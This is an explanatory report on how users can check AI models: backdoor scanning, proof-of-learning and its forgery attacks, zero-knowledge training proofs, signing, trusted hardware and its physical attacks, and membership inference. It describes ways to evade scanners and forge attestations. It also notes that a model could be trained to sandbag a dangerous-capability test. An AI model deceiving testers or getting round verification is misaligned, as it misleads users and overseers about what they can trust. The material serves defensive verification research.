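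How much a clean scan should reassure users depends on which backdoors attackers are likely to use. Suppose that one in 100 models on a download site is poisoned, always with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and that the scanner misses 5 in 41 of these, as it did in Microsoft's trials. After a clean scan, the chance that a model is poisoned falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If half the attackers use a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180. If they all do, it stays at 1 in 100. Some backdoors provably can't be found by any efficient test, but attackers can evade this scanner without them because its makers have published its limits.

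## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer could give users evidence of how it made a model, rather than leaving them to scan the finished model for tampering. Such evidence would help the clinic check its first two assumptions, that the training data were as described and that training followed the stated procedure. Software makers already offer something similar through reproducible builds, which let outsiders rebuild a program and compare their copy with the published one.

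### Why outsiders cannot rebuild a large model

The only known way to reproduce a model's weights is to repeat the training, so checking a large model this way would cost about as much as making it. The checker would also need the whole training set, which most developers keep secret, either to protect a commercial advantage or because it contains material they have no right to share.

A checker with the money and data to retrain the model would probably still get different weights. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each long sum among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each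 time. The differences are tiny, but they build up because each training step starts from the result of the last one.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how much a model's final weights differ when the same training run is repeated. They trained a small image classifier twice, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two sets of final weights were about 96% as far apart as those of two models with different starting weights and differently ordered data. Settings meant to make the arithmetic repeatable reduced the figure to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For a larger classifier, the settings did not reduce the gap.

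Training can sometimes be repeated exactly. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) repeated the very beginning of training for a language model with 100 million weights and got bit-for-bit identical results, but they used the same hardware both times. An outside checker would have to match the developer's chips and software just as closely.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues found a difference of only about 0.1% on the same scale over a single training step. They therefore proposed proof-of-learning, in which a verifier replays short stretches of training instead of the whole run. They intended it to help an owner prove that a stolen model is hers, and to help a company check the work of contractors who do part of its training.

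1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, every k steps. For every step, it also records which examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
2. The prover encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. It can keep the examples themselves private until the verifier asks for some of them, because the hashes stop it from substituting others later.
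3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the prover claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test compares each layer with the claimed distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, it must supply a proof for that model too.
4. For each epoch (one full pass through the training data), the verifier picks the stretches in which the weights changed most, because a forger who jumps from one point to another is likely to leave a large change.
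5. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen stretch, repeats the k steps on the recorded examples and compares its result, W′, with the next saved checkpoint, W.

It accepts the stretch if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance for numerical noise. The tolerance has to be larger than the noise in an honest run but much smaller than the distance between two unrelated models.

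The test of the starting weights is sensitive. The small classifier failed it after about seven training steps, when it was still hardly better than guessing.

Replaying a small part of the run may still expose most of the data. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, training took 200 epochs of 390 steps each. A verifier who replays four consecutive steps per epoch does about 1% of the work. But because the examples are reshuffled each epoch, the verifier sees about 87% of them at least once (1 − (1 − 4/390)²⁰⁰). For a language model trained on most of its text only once, replaying the same share of steps would expose only about 1% of the data. However, its checkpoints are much larger. Each saved copy of a model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes.

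### Forging a training history

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as honest training. They supported this with analysis and experiments on particular attacks, but they had no proof covering every attack. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues published a counterexample in which the forger has a stolen model but no training record. The forger chooses some starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and places false checkpoints along it, with gaps much smaller than δ. The forger then alters the training images until training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier replays the training from one false checkpoint, the weights stay close enough to where they started that they are also within δ of the next one, so the verifier accepts that stretch.

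*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that this attack worked only with long stretches and a generous tolerance, which the verifier can refuse. But it also describes attacks that worked under many different settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed. One weakness is that the verifier checks only the stretches with the largest changes, so a forger can arrange for it to check steps that will pass. Another is the tolerance, because nobody understands numerical noise well enough to set a δ that accepts every honest step and rejects every forged one.

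Proving the method secure would also require showing that knowing the final weights doesn't help a forger find a way to produce them with little computation. Fang and colleagues trace the difficulty of proving this to open problems in learning theory, and conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

Even a repaired version would not give the clinic what it needs. Jia and colleagues count a false record as a dishonest forgery only if producing it takes less computation than training the model, because a thief wants to avoid that work. A developer who wants to hide a backdoor has already trained the model and may be willing to do more computation to forge a convincing record.

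### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the secrets behind it. A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a particular set of weights results from running a stated algorithm on a particular set of data. The verifier does not see the data, and the developer can choose to hide the weights too.

To make such a claim about hidden data, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the data and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the data from the string, and the developer cannot later find different data that match it. A plain hash would also tie the developer to one file, but anyone who guessed the contents could confirm the guess by hashing them.

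For a large dataset, the developer can use a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. That hash commits the developer to every example in the dataset. To show that a given example belongs to a set of a million, the developer has to reveal only about 20 hashes.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a complete procedure:

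1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset and publishes a hash of the starting weights and a description of the training algorithm.
2. It selects examples for each step, either from a public random seed, so that anyone can repeat the selection, or secretly, with a proof that they belong to the committed dataset.
3. It proves that each step followed the algorithm.
4. It merges the proofs of all the steps into a single proof.
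5. The verifier checks that proof against the commitment, the hashes and the published algorithm.

For the simplest form of gradient descent, the third stage proves this equation for every step t:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

Here θ denotes the weights, g the gradient calculated from the selected examples, and η the learning rate. The developer must also prove that it calculated the gradient correctly, which is most of the work.

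It can be possible to check a long calculation without repeating it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple case in 1979. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. If C is wrong, the test will probably fail, and repeating it with new lists makes it very unlikely that a wrong answer will pass. For tables of 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while one test takes about 50 million. Proof systems use related shortcuts to check whole programs, and add randomness so that the verifier never sees the numbers.

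*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about.

### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes a lot of computation, although checking one takes little. According to *zkDL* (2023), which introduced an early method for proving how a neural network was trained, proof systems have no built-in way to handle some of the functions those networks use. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer also has to convert the weights to whole numbers and approximate some functions.

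Liu and Sharma describe the early systems, including one by Garg and colleagues from 2023, as limited to tiny models. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, extended the proofs to deep networks. *zkDL* reports proving times of less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 10 billion would need up to 17 minutes per step, and 100,000 steps would take up to about three years. The developer could shorten the wait by proving many steps at the same time on separate machines, but the total amount of computing would stay the same.

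Akgül and colleagues save work by covering only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged. The developer trains two thin tables of numbers, whose product is added to a large table of original weights. For a large table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the thinnest pair they tested has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full table.

Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so proving 5,000 steps one after another would take one to two days. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than a fifth of a second to check. The models were slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuned ones, with perplexity 2–3% higher. The extra time and small loss of quality look acceptable for a company that adapts an open-weight model to hospital letters. However, the proof starts from the existing model, so it provides no evidence about how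 somebody else pretrained it.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) considers full-sized language models, with 14 configurations from 125 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers estimated proving times by timing each type of operation on artificial data, then adding up the times according to how often each model uses that operation. They assumed one text of 512 tokens per step, far less than developers use in practice. They found that sharing a machine with other users could make the same job take up to 70 times as long.

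A developer can reduce the work a proof requires by proving less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, with an amount of work that does not depend on how long training took. This would help the clinic check the advertised quality of its summaries, but it would be little use against a backdoor, since the auditor's inputs would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

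### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, runs alongside the training program on the developer's machines and keeps a log. They accept some chance of missing a false step so that the system needs far fewer resources.

1. Before each step, the system records short fingerprints of the weights, the training examples and the optimizer state, which consists of running averages that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next.
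2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It then draws a random number to decide whether to replay the step. Because the draw comes after the fingerprints, a dishonest trainer cannot cheat only on steps that will escape a replay.
4. If it selects the step, it repeats the calculation with the declared algorithm and compares the results.
5. It adds a hash of the previous record, signs the new one and never uses that signing key again.

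The hashes chain the records together, so anyone who altered an old record would break the link to the next. The system also checks that each step starts from the weights the previous step ended with. It measures the size of the training code because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data there. A verifier can read the finished log from start to end on an ordinary processor, without training anything.

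The fingerprint of the weights is a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers that the system calculates quickly at every step. It multiplies each row of a weight table, θ, by a fixed table Q, which it generated at random:

r = θQ

If Q has one column, the sketch of a row is a single weighted sum. Changing one weight always changes the sum, but changes to two weights can cancel out. With l columns, a forger has to change at least l + 1 weights in the row to keep the sketch the same. A larger l therefore makes a random check more likely to hit a changed weight.

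Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, replaying 1% of steps. With 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Many developers could accept this overhead, but the tests used two GPUs and covered only 100 million tokens of training, far less than a finished model of that size normally gets. The largest commercial models are trained on thousands of GPUs, where the overhead might be different.

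The guarantee depends on who controls the logging program. The trainer runs it on his own machines, so he could forge a log if he could extract the program's keys or change how it works. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program to make this difficult, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. They do not claim that the obfuscation is completely secure, and no professional has audited it. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to produce a false but valid log, and it had not succeeded after eight hours, but this is only weak evidence that the program would resist a skilled attacker with months to work. They also describe a version that replaces the obfuscation with cryptographic proofs that the logging program ran correctly, but the speeds above are for the obfuscated version. Secure chips might also protect the program, but users would then have to trust the chip's maker.

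The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the tests suggest. When the system replays a step, it compares the sketches, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a forger changes a million of 2 billion weights in a way that affects neither the sketch nor the optimizer state. The system has a 1% chance of replaying that step and then a 1 in 2,000 chance of picking a changed weight, so its chance of catching the forger is 1 in 200,000. To see whether anyone could exploit this, Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's behaviour without changing its sketch. The system detected all the altered models they report, which is encouraging, but a better attack might exist.

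### How much does replaying 1% of steps catch?

Random replay can easily miss a single false step, even if each replay is perfect. If the verifier replays 1% of steps at random, each false step has a 99% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all of n false steps is 0.99ⁿ. For 300 false steps this is about 5%, so someone who cheats throughout a long run will probably be caught. But if only one step is false, a verifier who replays 10% of steps will still miss it 90% of the time.

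A backdoor may not need many false steps. Souly and colleagues planted one with 250 poisoned documents. If a trainer secretly added each document to a different step, random replay would have about an 8% chance of missing them all. But a single step in training a large model can cover thousands of documents. If the trainer put all 250 into ten steps, random replay would miss them about 90% of the time, though the backdoor might not work with the poison so concentrated. In their main tests, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run, which makes it easiest for random replay to catch.

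A trainer could also repeat the whole run until he got lucky. With 300 false steps, he would need about 20 attempts on average. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register every attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. That rule may be hard to apply because large training runs sometimes crash for innocent reasons.

The same arithmetic applies to some zero-knowledge systems. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes two, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that save work by proving only randomly selected parts of training.

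### Correct execution and responsible training

Even if the clinic's developer could prove every step of training, a dishonest developer could still plant a backdoor by putting the poisoned documents in the committed dataset. The proof would be valid because every step would be genuine. An honest developer who had collected the same documents by accident would get the same valid proof. If the data were public, other people could search them for poison, but a zero-knowledge proof keeps the data hidden.

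A proof also doesn't guarantee that the developer's description of its data is true. In the system Akgül and colleagues propose, the commitment includes a label giving each example's source and licence, and the developer can prove that it kept to quotas, such as a limit on the share of texts in one language. But if a supplier sold stolen hospital letters as licensed ones, the developer would be committing to a false label. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for programs that fetch a weather report. Cryptography can show which website the report came from, but not whether the report is accurate.

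The data may also be lawful and clean but badly chosen. A developer could prove that it trained correctly on the data it had, even if it had left out letters from children's hospitals or used laypeople instead of doctors to rate the practice summaries. Similarly, a proof covering the training code that Anthropic actually ran would not have revealed the error that exposed a model's reasoning to its grader. To find such a fault, someone has to read the procedure and understand why it is bad. Publishing the procedure at least lets experts criticise it, though the clinic would have to rely on them to do so.

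The starting weights raise a similar problem. Liu and Sharma give them to the verifier and assume that the trainer cannot hide much in them that inspection would miss. That assumption can fail, at least for simple networks. Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor in one by tampering with its random weights.

A proof also covers only the run that the developer chooses to prove. The developer may have trained ten versions and kept the one that did best on a public test, perhaps by luck. The proof ends with a commitment to a particular set of weights. A user of an open-weight model can check the downloaded file against that commitment, but the clinic uses a hosted model and has no file to check.

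## What do signed records and secure hardware prove?

Proofs of training still take too much computation for the largest models. A developer can instead write down how it made a model and sign the record, which takes less computation. Anyone who has the model's file can check the signature. The clinic doesn't have the file, but some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running. That statement could give the clinic evidence about which model is answering and what happens to its letters.

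### Signed statements about a model

A model's provenance is the record of where the model and its data came from and what people did to them. A developer can turn that record into an attestation, a signed statement about what the developer ran or produced, bound to a particular file or machine. For a model, the statement includes a hash of the weights. Verification fails if somebody changes the statement or attaches it to different weights.

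*Attesting LLM Pipelines* lists what a training attestation could cover: the datasets and the rules for sampling from them, the training code, the supporting software, the settings and random seeds, the type of processor, and the start and end times. The developer would record this information using in-toto, an open format for describing how software was made, and sign the record with Sigstore, an open-source signing system.

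Sigstore lets developers sign their work without guarding a private key for years. The signer logs in to an existing account, such as work email, and Sigstore issues that identity a certificate that expires within minutes. It also records the signature in a public log, where a company can check whether anyone else has signed in its name.

A model usually consists of many files, and a user who checked them one by one might miss a swapped one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of all the files and their hashes. To check a model, the user runs a single command, naming the expected signer, and the command recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (OpenSSF, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue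 and Google's Kaggle, two sites where people download models, have adopted the format.

When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, they had yet to add planned details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware. A user can therefore use a basic signature of this kind to check who signed a model, but not how they made it.

### A valid signature on a false statement

Suppose a company called Medisum releases an open-weight model for summarising hospital letters. In a signed statement, the company gives the hash of the weights and says it trained the model on two million letters, none of which named a patient. A hospital downloads the model and checks the signature.

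If someone at the download site changes even one weight, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If they also replace the signature, the new one may be valid, but it carries their identity instead of Medisum's. The hospital will notice this only if it specified whose signature it expected.

Now suppose that nobody has touched the file, but a supplier left patients' names in 40,000 of the letters. The check succeeds because it compares only hashes and keys, not the letters themselves. It would also succeed if Medisum's managers had known about the names and lied. The signature proves that Medisum made the statement and that the hospital has the file Medisum meant, but not that the statement is true.

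The hospital still benefits, because Medisum can't later deny what it said. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, bases its whole approach in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) on this. The group treats every claim about a model as ending with "as attested by identity A", whether the claim is about the file's hash, how A made the model, or the model's test score. Users choose whose claims to accept, and they can stop accepting A's if one proves false. This works better against a company with a reputation to lose than against someone who can start again under a new name.

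If a company signs a model only at release, an insider could alter the weights after training ends, and the altered file would then carry a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants developers to sign the model at the end of training and again at publication.

An organisation can also refuse to use models that lack good records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a gate that checks signatures, rejects file formats that can run hidden programs when opened, and scans for malicious code. The gate then admits the model, blocks it, or holds it for a person to examine. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet, and it says that a subtle backdoor in the weights could get through.

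### How a trusted execution environment works

A signed record is only as trustworthy as its signer. With a trusted execution environment, the signer is a processor. The environment is a protected area where a program can run without the computer's operator being able to read or alter it, even if the operator controls all the other software on the machine. This approach, which the industry calls confidential computing, began with ordinary processors. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended it to GPUs with its Hopper chips.

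A user of a hosted model would rely on four steps, which the user's device can carry out with the server in a moment:

1. Isolation. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that it does not give to other software. If the cloud company's own software reads that memory, it gets only scrambled data.
2. Measurement. As the program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code. This hash is called the measurement.
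3. Signature. The user's device sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The processor puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a private key held in the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. Comparison. The device checks the signature and certificate, makes sure that the manufacturer has not cancelled them, and compares the measurement with a published value. If they match, it encrypts the user's prompt for the program and sends it.

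The published value is useful only if somebody has examined the code it corresponds to. The weights also need their own hash, which the measured program can check when it loads them.

### Training, testing and serving

The technique is most useful for serving a model. A valid report could show that software with a known hash loaded weights with a known hash, which is much stronger evidence than a user could get from the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) says that the provider would have to offer attestation, use open-source serving software, and give users a way to obtain or verify the model's hash. A developer could publish the hash of its weights while keeping the weights secret. The clinic could then tell whether this week's answers came from the same weights as last week's, but it would learn nothing about how the developer trained the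 model.

To test a model, a protected program could load its weights, ask it a fixed set of questions, and sign the score together with the weights' hash. The clinic could then confirm that the model summarising its letters was the one that received the advertised score. It would still have to trust that the developer had not rigged the test.

A protected training program could record hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced. The developer would find this log harder to forge than one made by an unprotected program on the developer's own machines. As with cryptographic proofs, the record would be genuine even if the training data were poisoned.

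Cai and colleagues measured what protection costs when serving a language model with 8 billion weights on a single NVIDIA H100.

| | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, 1 request at a time | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |
| Delay before first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Delay before first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |

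A busy provider would care most about the 3%, which looks tolerable, and no user would notice an extra 11 milliseconds. But this test used one GPU, and large commercial models run on many at once. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

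### Promises about prompts

The clinic can't watch its provider's servers handle its letters, but the provider could run software that can't save letters and use attestation to show the clinic that the servers are running that software.

Apple introduced such a service in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that staff have no special access that would bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and that an attacker cannot single out a particular user's data. The service is also meant to keep nothing after it answers. As Converge Digest reports, each server sends the user's device an attestation, which lets the device compare the server's software with a public log. Anyone can read the log, which is designed so that Apple can add entries but not alter old ones. To save prompts secretly with different software,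 Apple would have to list that software in the log, where researchers could find it, or defeat the check.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software and keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the service. For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's failure should not be enough to expose the data. Apple said it would introduce the protections gradually during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

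Meta offers a similar service, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems sells Contrast, which other companies can use to build their own. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that both are vulnerable to an attack studied by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues. The user's device receives a valid report about the software on a genuine server, but an attacker has silently redirected the connection to a compromised server, so the device encrypts the user's data for that one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

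A service like this would help the clinic only if it protected the letters all the way from the clinic's computers to the model. If the reseller decrypted the letters before passing them on, it could keep copies even if the developer attested to all of its own servers.

### Who can check what

In Apple's service, the user's phone makes these comparisons automatically. Apple wrote the phone's software, so the user still has to trust Apple to have built the check properly. But a researcher with a suitable Mac can also use the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check that the public log is consistent, download each release, run it on a simulated server, and modify it to see how it behaves.

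| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| A downloaded model is the file the developer signed | Any user who can run one command and knows whose signature to expect |
| A server runs publicly listed software | The user's device, if its maker built in the check |
| The log of software is complete and unaltered | A specialist with the right tools |
| The listed software does not keep or leak prompts | A specialist who studies the code, though flaws may escape notice |
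| The chip protects its memory and keys | The manufacturer, and to some extent researchers with laboratory equipment |

Outside researchers cannot watch some steps, such as setting up the servers. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) sets out management's claims about its controls over the system that prepares the servers. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026, and its auditor is the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The clinic could read it, or pay a consultant to examine a provider's attestations, but either way it would be relying on someone else's competence.

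### What the user still has to trust

Attestation shrinks the trusted computing base, because the user no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or its management software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, sets out what is left. With the program itself added, the list is:

1. The chip maker. It designs the protection and certifies the keys, so if it were dishonest, or a government coerced it, it could certify a key for a machine with no protection at all.
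2. The chip's keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret from which an older AMD server chip derives its signing key. They did it with software alone. Anyone who obtains such a secret can sign false reports that look genuine.
3. The chip's own software and its internal wiring. Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud host exploited the way an AMD chip sets up its memory during start-up. The host could then read protected memory and forge reports without touching the hardware. For NVIDIA's GPUs, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a proprietary and highly complex system that researchers find hard to inspect.
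4. Whoever has physical possession of the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out the oddity that this is usually the cloud company, which the design distrusts as a manager of software but trusts not to tamper with the hardware.
5. The measured program. If it contains a line that emails every letter to a stranger, the attestation will accurately identify that program.

A program can also leak secrets without any such line. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious cloud host inferred private data from timing and from a protected program's patterns of memory use. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines, so someone also has to check that the program follows them.

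### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that attacks using physical access cost much less than most people had assumed. Intel and AMD gave up some protection so that the memory encryption in their server chips could handle very large memories. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result while the key is unchanged, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets.

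Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, put a device between a server's processor and its memory. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted keys from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date. These keys let them sign reports for software running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running a language model application outside any protected environment.

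In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited a different weakness with a device that stops new data from reaching memory, so the processor reads the old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the chip cannot detect that it is out of date. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's chips. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's chips as more limited. The device costs under $200, but the attacker also needs control of the server's software and a short time alone with the machine.

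Both manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates that AMD provided as an extra precaution against another attack that requires physical access.

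Intel cancelled keys that the *TEE.fail* researchers had used to demonstrate fake reports. Checking software with an outdated list of cancelled keys will still accept those fakes. Cancelling keys also leaves the encryption unchanged, and according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel cannot change it with an update to existing chips.

The manufacturers are right about what they promised, and Intel cites a 2021 document that stated the limits of this encryption. But many services use the technology so that customers don't have to trust the operator, who often has the easiest physical access to the machines. A cloud company could attack its own machines, or a government could order it to. If the clinic's reseller only rents servers in someone else's data centre, it would need to get someone into the building to carry out the attack. Attestation therefore still protects well against a dishonest reseller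 of this kind, but much less well against a dishonest owner of the hardware.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that until manufacturers change the hardware, users can protect themselves indirectly by verifying which organisation manages a server. Some services have started to accept only processors in known data centres. This partial remedy would stop a hobbyist with a device at home from posing as a cloud company, but users would still have to trust the cloud company's guards and staff.

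### Hardware designed to record training

Today's protected environments were built mainly to keep customers' data private. In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose hardware for verifying how a model was trained. They intend it for international agreements under which rival governments would want proof that the others were keeping to agreed limits, but would not want to reveal their own methods.

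In one proposed design, each AI chip sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt and sign it. The guarantee processors of many chips can combine their records into a single claim, for example that a developer used less than a certain amount of computation to train a model, without disclosing the exact amount. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the signing keys, and the owners could choose to have it destroy the chip too. Anyone could inspect the designs, and the parties would also have to monitor the factories.

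The same records could show which training methods a developer used, or that a model scored below a given limit on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues warn that the test result may mislead, because a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. The hardware might be able to show that no such training took place, but they think this would be very difficult to do while keeping the developer's methods private. They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

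The enclosure would need to withstand attack by a government that physically possesses the chip, but a $200 device defeats some of the protections sold today. The records would also cover only chips with the extra hardware. A developer could hide a training run by using ordinary chips, and a clinic reading the signed record of the official run would have no way to know.

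## Can anyone check that data was left out of training or deleted afterwards?

A signed or proved record of a training run can show that particular data was used, but patients usually want evidence that the developer left their letters out or has since deleted them. A complete training log could show whether one patient's letter was used, but the developer keeps the log, so researchers have also looked for evidence in the model itself.

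### Guessing from a model's behaviour

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data, usually by checking how well the model fits that record. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to tell training records from others. They needed only black-box access and found that classifiers trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, so knowing that someone's record was in it reveals that they were in hospital.

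For a language model, the simplest test uses the loss, a number that is low when the model predicts a text well. If the loss on the patient's letter is below some threshold, the tester guesses that the letter was in the training data. But a routine letter is easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on it. Later tests therefore estimate how likely the observed loss would be for models trained with the letter and for models trained without it, and compare the two.

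Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often mistake records that closely resemble training data for records the developer used. A specialist who writes every letter from the same template would produce many such records. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them were in the training data. A developer accused in court could discredit the test by showing the judge how badly it performs within such a group.

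### Why a guess is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more general objection. To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the test rarely accuses an innocent developer. For a record x, that false-alarm rate is

Pr[the test says "yes" about x, given that the developer trained without x]

The probability of a false alarm covers all the models that training without x might have produced. Researchers can estimate it in a laboratory by training many such models and counting the false alarms. For a large commercial model, they would need the rest of the developer's data, its exact procedure and enough money to repeat the training.

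Some researchers instead run the test on texts the model can't have seen, such as news articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Even if the articles were comparable, the estimated false-alarm rate could be wrong for the accuser's article. Suppose that models trained without that article have a low loss on it half the time, by chance, and always have a high loss on the other articles. The test will raise no false alarms on the other articles, even though its false-alarm rate for the accuser's article is 50%.

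Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the differences between them, but it works only for texts from that short period. The developer may also have last copied the website a year before the cut-off.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with the author's unreleased drafts. In reply, Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, but not on the books, would still predict the text better with "Harry Potter" in it, because many other people have written about him. Similarly, a model might have learned about a patient's operation from a local newspaper without training on her letter.

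The developer has the training data and can train comparison models, or at least small ones. Membership inference is therefore more useful to a developer testing its own model for privacy leaks before release than to an outsider trying to prove misconduct.

### Planting a marked record

The data's owner can avoid the problem by preparing in advance. The clinic could generate 1,000 random strings of characters, choose one at random, and add it to the letters it sends to the provider. Researchers call the added string a canary. Later, the clinic would measure the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and rank them from lowest to highest.

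If the developer never trained on the letters, the model has no connection with the clinic's choice, so the chosen string is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. The false-alarm rate of a test that accuses the developer when the string is among the k lowest is therefore at most

k / |X|

where |X| is the number of strings. For the ten lowest out of 1,000, that is 1%. Nobody has to retrain anything, because the clinic made the random choice itself and knows the probabilities.

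This calculation holds only if the string was chosen at random and the choice didn't influence anything else the developer might collect. Quoting the string on a website, for example, would spoil the test. The clinic also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide. If the string ranks near the top, the clinic has good evidence that the developer broke its promise never to train on letters. If it ranks in the middle, the developer may have kept its promise, removed odd-looking strings before training, or used the letters without the model memorising the string.

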